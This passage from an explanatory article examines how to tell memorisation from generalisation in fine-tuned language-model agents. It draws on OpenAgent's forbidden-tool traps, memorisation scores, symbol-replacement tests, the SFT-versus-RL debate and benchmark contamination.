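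Testing the agent at several points in training also helps. More training doesn't make the altered test harder, so if the gap widens while the baseline holds steady, the cause is a change in the model. Lin and colleagues saw this in most of their SFT runs, where success under the new instructions rose briefly and then collapsed. The share of responses that used the permitted commands fell too. However, training could also widen the gap by damaging the model's general ability to follow instructions, so the old answers are better evidence of memorisation.

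### Calls to a forbidden tool

In OpenAgent's trap, a familiar tool stays on the list, but its new description rules out its old use, so calls to that tool are direct evidence of the old behaviour. The table shows how frequent these calls are, presumably as a share of all calls.

| Agent | Distance tool | Coordinate lookup | Adult price tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 7.9% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
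| SFT, 200 steps | 16.1% | 18.6% | 37.9% |
| SFT, 800 steps | 22.0% | 7.6% | 23.4% |
| RL, 40 steps | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| RL, 280 steps | 6.4% | 0.1% | 4.8% |

The untuned model sometimes called the forbidden tools even though it had no training on them. This is understandable, because a tool named `calculate_distance_by_coords` sounds as if it calculates distances. The SFT agent's call rates should therefore be compared with the untuned model's, not with zero. SFT made the agent far more likely to call all three forbidden tools. Both models saw the same names and descriptions, so this increase is good evidence that the SFT agent memorised the tools' old uses.

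The RL agent called the forbidden distance tool slightly less often than the untuned model did, so something other than memorisation probably caused it to lose most of the 204 questions there, as with its losses on the coordinate lookup. Its calls to the forbidden price tool rose during training, which suggests a small amount of memorisation.

The SFT agent's retention in the price trap already showed that the gap did not widen late in training. The other two traps follow the same pattern from step 400 on, so the agent must have started to rely on the old names early.

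The trap also has a flaw that makes it more reasonable to trust the familiar name. In one printed transcript, the coordinate lookup is described as always returning the location of the Eiffel Tower. An agent used it anyway to look up "tyxbwszy" and received a point in Beijing. This was the wrong location for "tyxbwszy", but it also contradicted the description, so the agent had some reason to think the tool still worked as before. A fairer trap would make the tool behave as described.

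### A score for inconsistency

Xie and colleagues turned the argument from drop to memorisation into a number. Their score is

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small alteration. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those when altered, its consistency is 0.6 and its score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A score near zero can mean that the model reasons reliably or that it solves almost nothing, so accuracy has to appear next to it.

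The score doesn't separate memorisation from chance. An agent with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would get the original right and the altered version wrong 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 of the time, without memorising anything. Testers can estimate how much of the score is due to chance by running the original questions twice and treating the second run as the "altered" one.

Calculating the exact score for OpenAgent would require question-by-question results, but the totals give a range. The SFT agent solved 724 of the 880 original questions and 359 with the price trap. It must have solved between 203 and 359 questions in both versions, because 724 and 359 add up to 203 more than 880. The score is therefore between (724 − 359)/880 = 0.41 and (724 − 203)/880 = 0.59. The same calculation gives 0.27 to 0.36 for the RL agent and 0.09 to 0.29 for the untuned model.

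The SFT agent is thus less consistent than the RL agent, whatever the true values are. But the untuned model also scores at least 0.09, and it can't have memorised OpenAgent's training data. The formula measures inconsistency, and linking that inconsistency to training requires a comparison with the untuned model.

A high memorisation score is also compatible with real learning. Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, both now old, and found scores of about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight characters. Yet both models improved on new puzzles, including ones with more or fewer characters than in training. As Llama3-8B trained, its memorisation score rose even though a smaller share of its successes were fragile. This can happen because the score is accuracy multiplied by the share of successes that are fragile. If accuracy rises from 0.3 to 1.0 while that share falls from 0.8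 to 0.5, the score rises from 0.24 to 0.50.

### Changing the symbols

Ma and colleagues use a simpler measure. They replace the symbols in a task, keep the rule, and calculate

Δ = accuracy with the usual symbols − accuracy with the new ones.

The binary sum 01000110 + 00011111 = 01100101 becomes ABAAABBA + AAABBBBB = ABBAABAB when A stands for 0 and B for 1. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell by 0.42 when the symbols for numbers changed and by 0.11 when the symbols for operations changed. Ma and colleagues conclude that models depend more on memorised numbers than on memorised operators. The larger drop may instead occur because new digits require more translation, since a sum contains many digits and only one plus sign.

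They also suggest that asking a model to reason step by step may increase its dependence on memory, because Δ sometimes rises. But Δ can also rise because the model solves more of the original tasks, which gives its score further to fall. Step-by-step reasoning raised QwQ-32B's average accuracy from 0.22 to 0.50, and its Δ for number symbols rose from 0.23 to 0.50.

Their training experiment is more informative. After Llama-3.1-8B practised with replaced symbols, its accuracy on a task with the same replacements rose from 13% to 60%, but its accuracy on a task with different replacements did not rise similarly. It had apparently learned one new set of symbols without learning to work with any set. A model that passes an altered test after practising that kind of alteration may have done the same.

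### The dispute over SFT and RL

The title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* is the best-known claim about memorisation in this field. Besides the card game, the study used V-IRL, a navigation task in which the model follows walking directions through real city streets. The model chose compass directions such as "northeast" in training, but had to choose relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. The card game and V-IRL each had a text version and an image version. SFT and RL both continued from the same checkpoint of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already had some SFT.

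| Test with the new rule | Shared checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

(The card-game figures are the share of games solved. The navigation figures are the share of single steps taken correctly.)

In text navigation, SFT's score fell on an altered test where the shared checkpoint had scored 80.8%, so the model had been able to handle the new format. These figures don't show whether it then went back to compass directions, but the Sokoban results make this likely.

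The evidence that RL generalises is weaker. After RL, the model still failed 85% of the text card games with the new rule. RL's gain also depended on how many times the model could check and revise its answer during training and testing. The gain was 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking and 0.48 with one.

Without prior SFT, every RL run on the card game failed because the base model's answers were too disorganised to earn rewards. When RL started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, the model kept applying the training rule, so an agent trained with RL can still depend on memorised behaviour.

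### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Lin and colleagues blame the training data. If every prompt gives the same four commands, a model can ignore that part of the prompt and do just as well in training. They therefore replaced the commands with different random words in each example and explained them in the prompt. Qwen's success with new Sokoban commands rose from 0 to between 0.84 and 0.92, and it stopped using the old commands. When the examples also included written reasoning, it reached 0.97 to 1.00, compared with 0.55 to 0.76 for RL. It also did better than the RL model on larger grids and with more boxes.

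This refutes the idea that SFT can only memorise, but it isn't a fair comparison with RL. The written reasoning came from another model that had learned the games through RL. The published results include no separate RL run with random command words. The RL version of Llama solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles, so it was a weak baseline.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the quantity of training data matters too. With RL, the model makes eight attempts at each problem, whereas with SFT in such comparisons it often gets one correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve tasks from other areas. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one solution per problem did worse than RL. With as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, SFT did almost as well as RL.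 After they added about 98,000 incorrect attempts, it matched RL. SFT did better than RL when 10% of the examples came from a larger model. The other 90% came from the RL-trained model, so here too SFT's success depended a lot on RL.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that generalisation also depends on training time and model capability. They trained Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, its scores outside mathematics had improved little or fallen. After eight passes, its coding score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% and its science score from 44.1% to 63.3%. Scores often dipped before they recovered, so an early test would have been misleading. The same training gave a 1.7B model small gains at best.

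These replies use "generalise" in two senses. Lin and colleagues, like the original study, test whether a model obeys a changed rule. Hou and colleagues, and Ren and colleagues, test whether training in mathematics helps in other subjects. A model could improve at science and still count a king as 10 after the rule changes, so only the first kind of result bears directly on the original claim.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still accepts that RL has an advantage in models that handle images, but it looks for the explanation in the data and tries to close the gap by filtering SFT examples. Software bugs can also distort comparisons between training methods. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which some newer methods had appeared to beat SFT followed by RL only because of bugs in the training framework.

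### What OpenAgent adds to the dispute

OpenAgent extends the comparison to agents that use tools over several steps. Neither of its trained agents outperforms the other on every test, so the useful question is which features each one depends on.

But Lv and colleagues' PAFT agent, also trained by SFT but on partly altered data, lost 4.1% in the price trap, compared with 50.4% for the ordinary agent. The ordinary agent's reliance on tool names was therefore due more to its uniform data than to SFT. They did not train an RL agent on the altered data, so it's unclear whether SFT or RL would make better use of it.

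The comparison doesn't establish why the two main agents differ. Unlike the SFT agent, the RL agent met errors in training and made eight attempts at each question, and either difference could explain part of its advantage. Both agents started from the same 7B model, and Ren and colleagues found that the benefits of SFT depend heavily on the model's capability. The SFT agent may also have stopped training too early, since its score with reversed tools rose most in the last 200 steps.

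A better experiment would train agents with SFT and with RL, using both fixed and varied tool names for each method. The SFT agents would need as many demonstrations of recovery from errors as the RL agents have attempts. Several seeds and at least one larger model would show whether the result holds beyond a single run.

### Models with unknown training data

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outside testers can't be sure which tasks are new to a model. The data may include public test questions, a problem known as contamination. Xie et al. and Ma et al. both tested commercial models with altered tasks. Such tests can show that a model is inconsistent, but proving that memorisation is the reason is much harder when nobody outside the company has seen the training data or an untrained version of the model.

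Newly generated tasks help rule out memorised answers. Xie and colleagues wrote a program that can produce about 10²⁴ different puzzles with eight characters, so a new one is almost certainly absent from any training set. But the model may have practised on thousands of similar puzzles and memorised a routine that works only for puzzles of that type.

Testers can also write fresh tasks after a model's training data were collected, and compare its scores on old and fresh tasks. The fresh tasks may be harder, though. An earlier model whose data predate both sets can serve as a control:

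estimated contamination = (old − fresh) for the tested model − (old − fresh) for the earlier model.

Suppose the tested model scores 80% on old tasks and 60% on fresh ones, and the earlier model scores 50% and 45%. Difficulty then accounts for about 5 points of the tested model's 20-point drop, and the other 15 may be due to contamination. The estimate is rough because a difference in difficulty may not affect a weak and a strong model equally.

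SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real open-source software, shows how hard such scores are to interpret. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on it. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a lower score on a newer benchmark doesn't show how much of the old score came from memory.

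Faulty tests can occasionally help expose memorisation. If a test requires an arbitrary detail that the task never mentions, such as a particular function name, a model that supplies it has probably seen the published solution.

### From observed pattern to justified conclusion

Each conclusion below concerns only the feature that the testers changed. An agent may have memorised tool names and still apply discount rules flexibly.

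| Observed pattern | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|
| The score drops, and there are no controls | The agent is less reliable after this change, for unknown reasons |
| The results change no more than between two runs of the original | There is no evidence that the change matters |
| People, or the model before training, lose as much | The altered task is probably harder |
| A known solution fails on the altered task | The task is broken, and testers should remove it or use it to test refusal |
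| The content is right but the format is wrong | The agent has a format problem |
| The agent fails when a familiar word has a new meaning, but not when a neutral word has that meaning | The change conflicts with an earlier belief, perhaps from pretraining |
| The gap widens during training while the baseline holds | Training has made the agent less adaptable, and memorisation is likely |
| Wrong answers fit the old rule, or the agent uses a forbidden tool more than it did before training | The agent has memorised the old rule or the tool's old use |
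| The score holds | The agent doesn't noticeably depend on this feature |
| A model does better on old public tasks than on fresh ones, by more than an earlier model that saw neither | Contamination probably raised the score on the old tasks |
| An SFT agent shows signs of memorisation and an RL agent doesn't, with one run each and different training experience | These two agents differ, but the training method may not be the cause |
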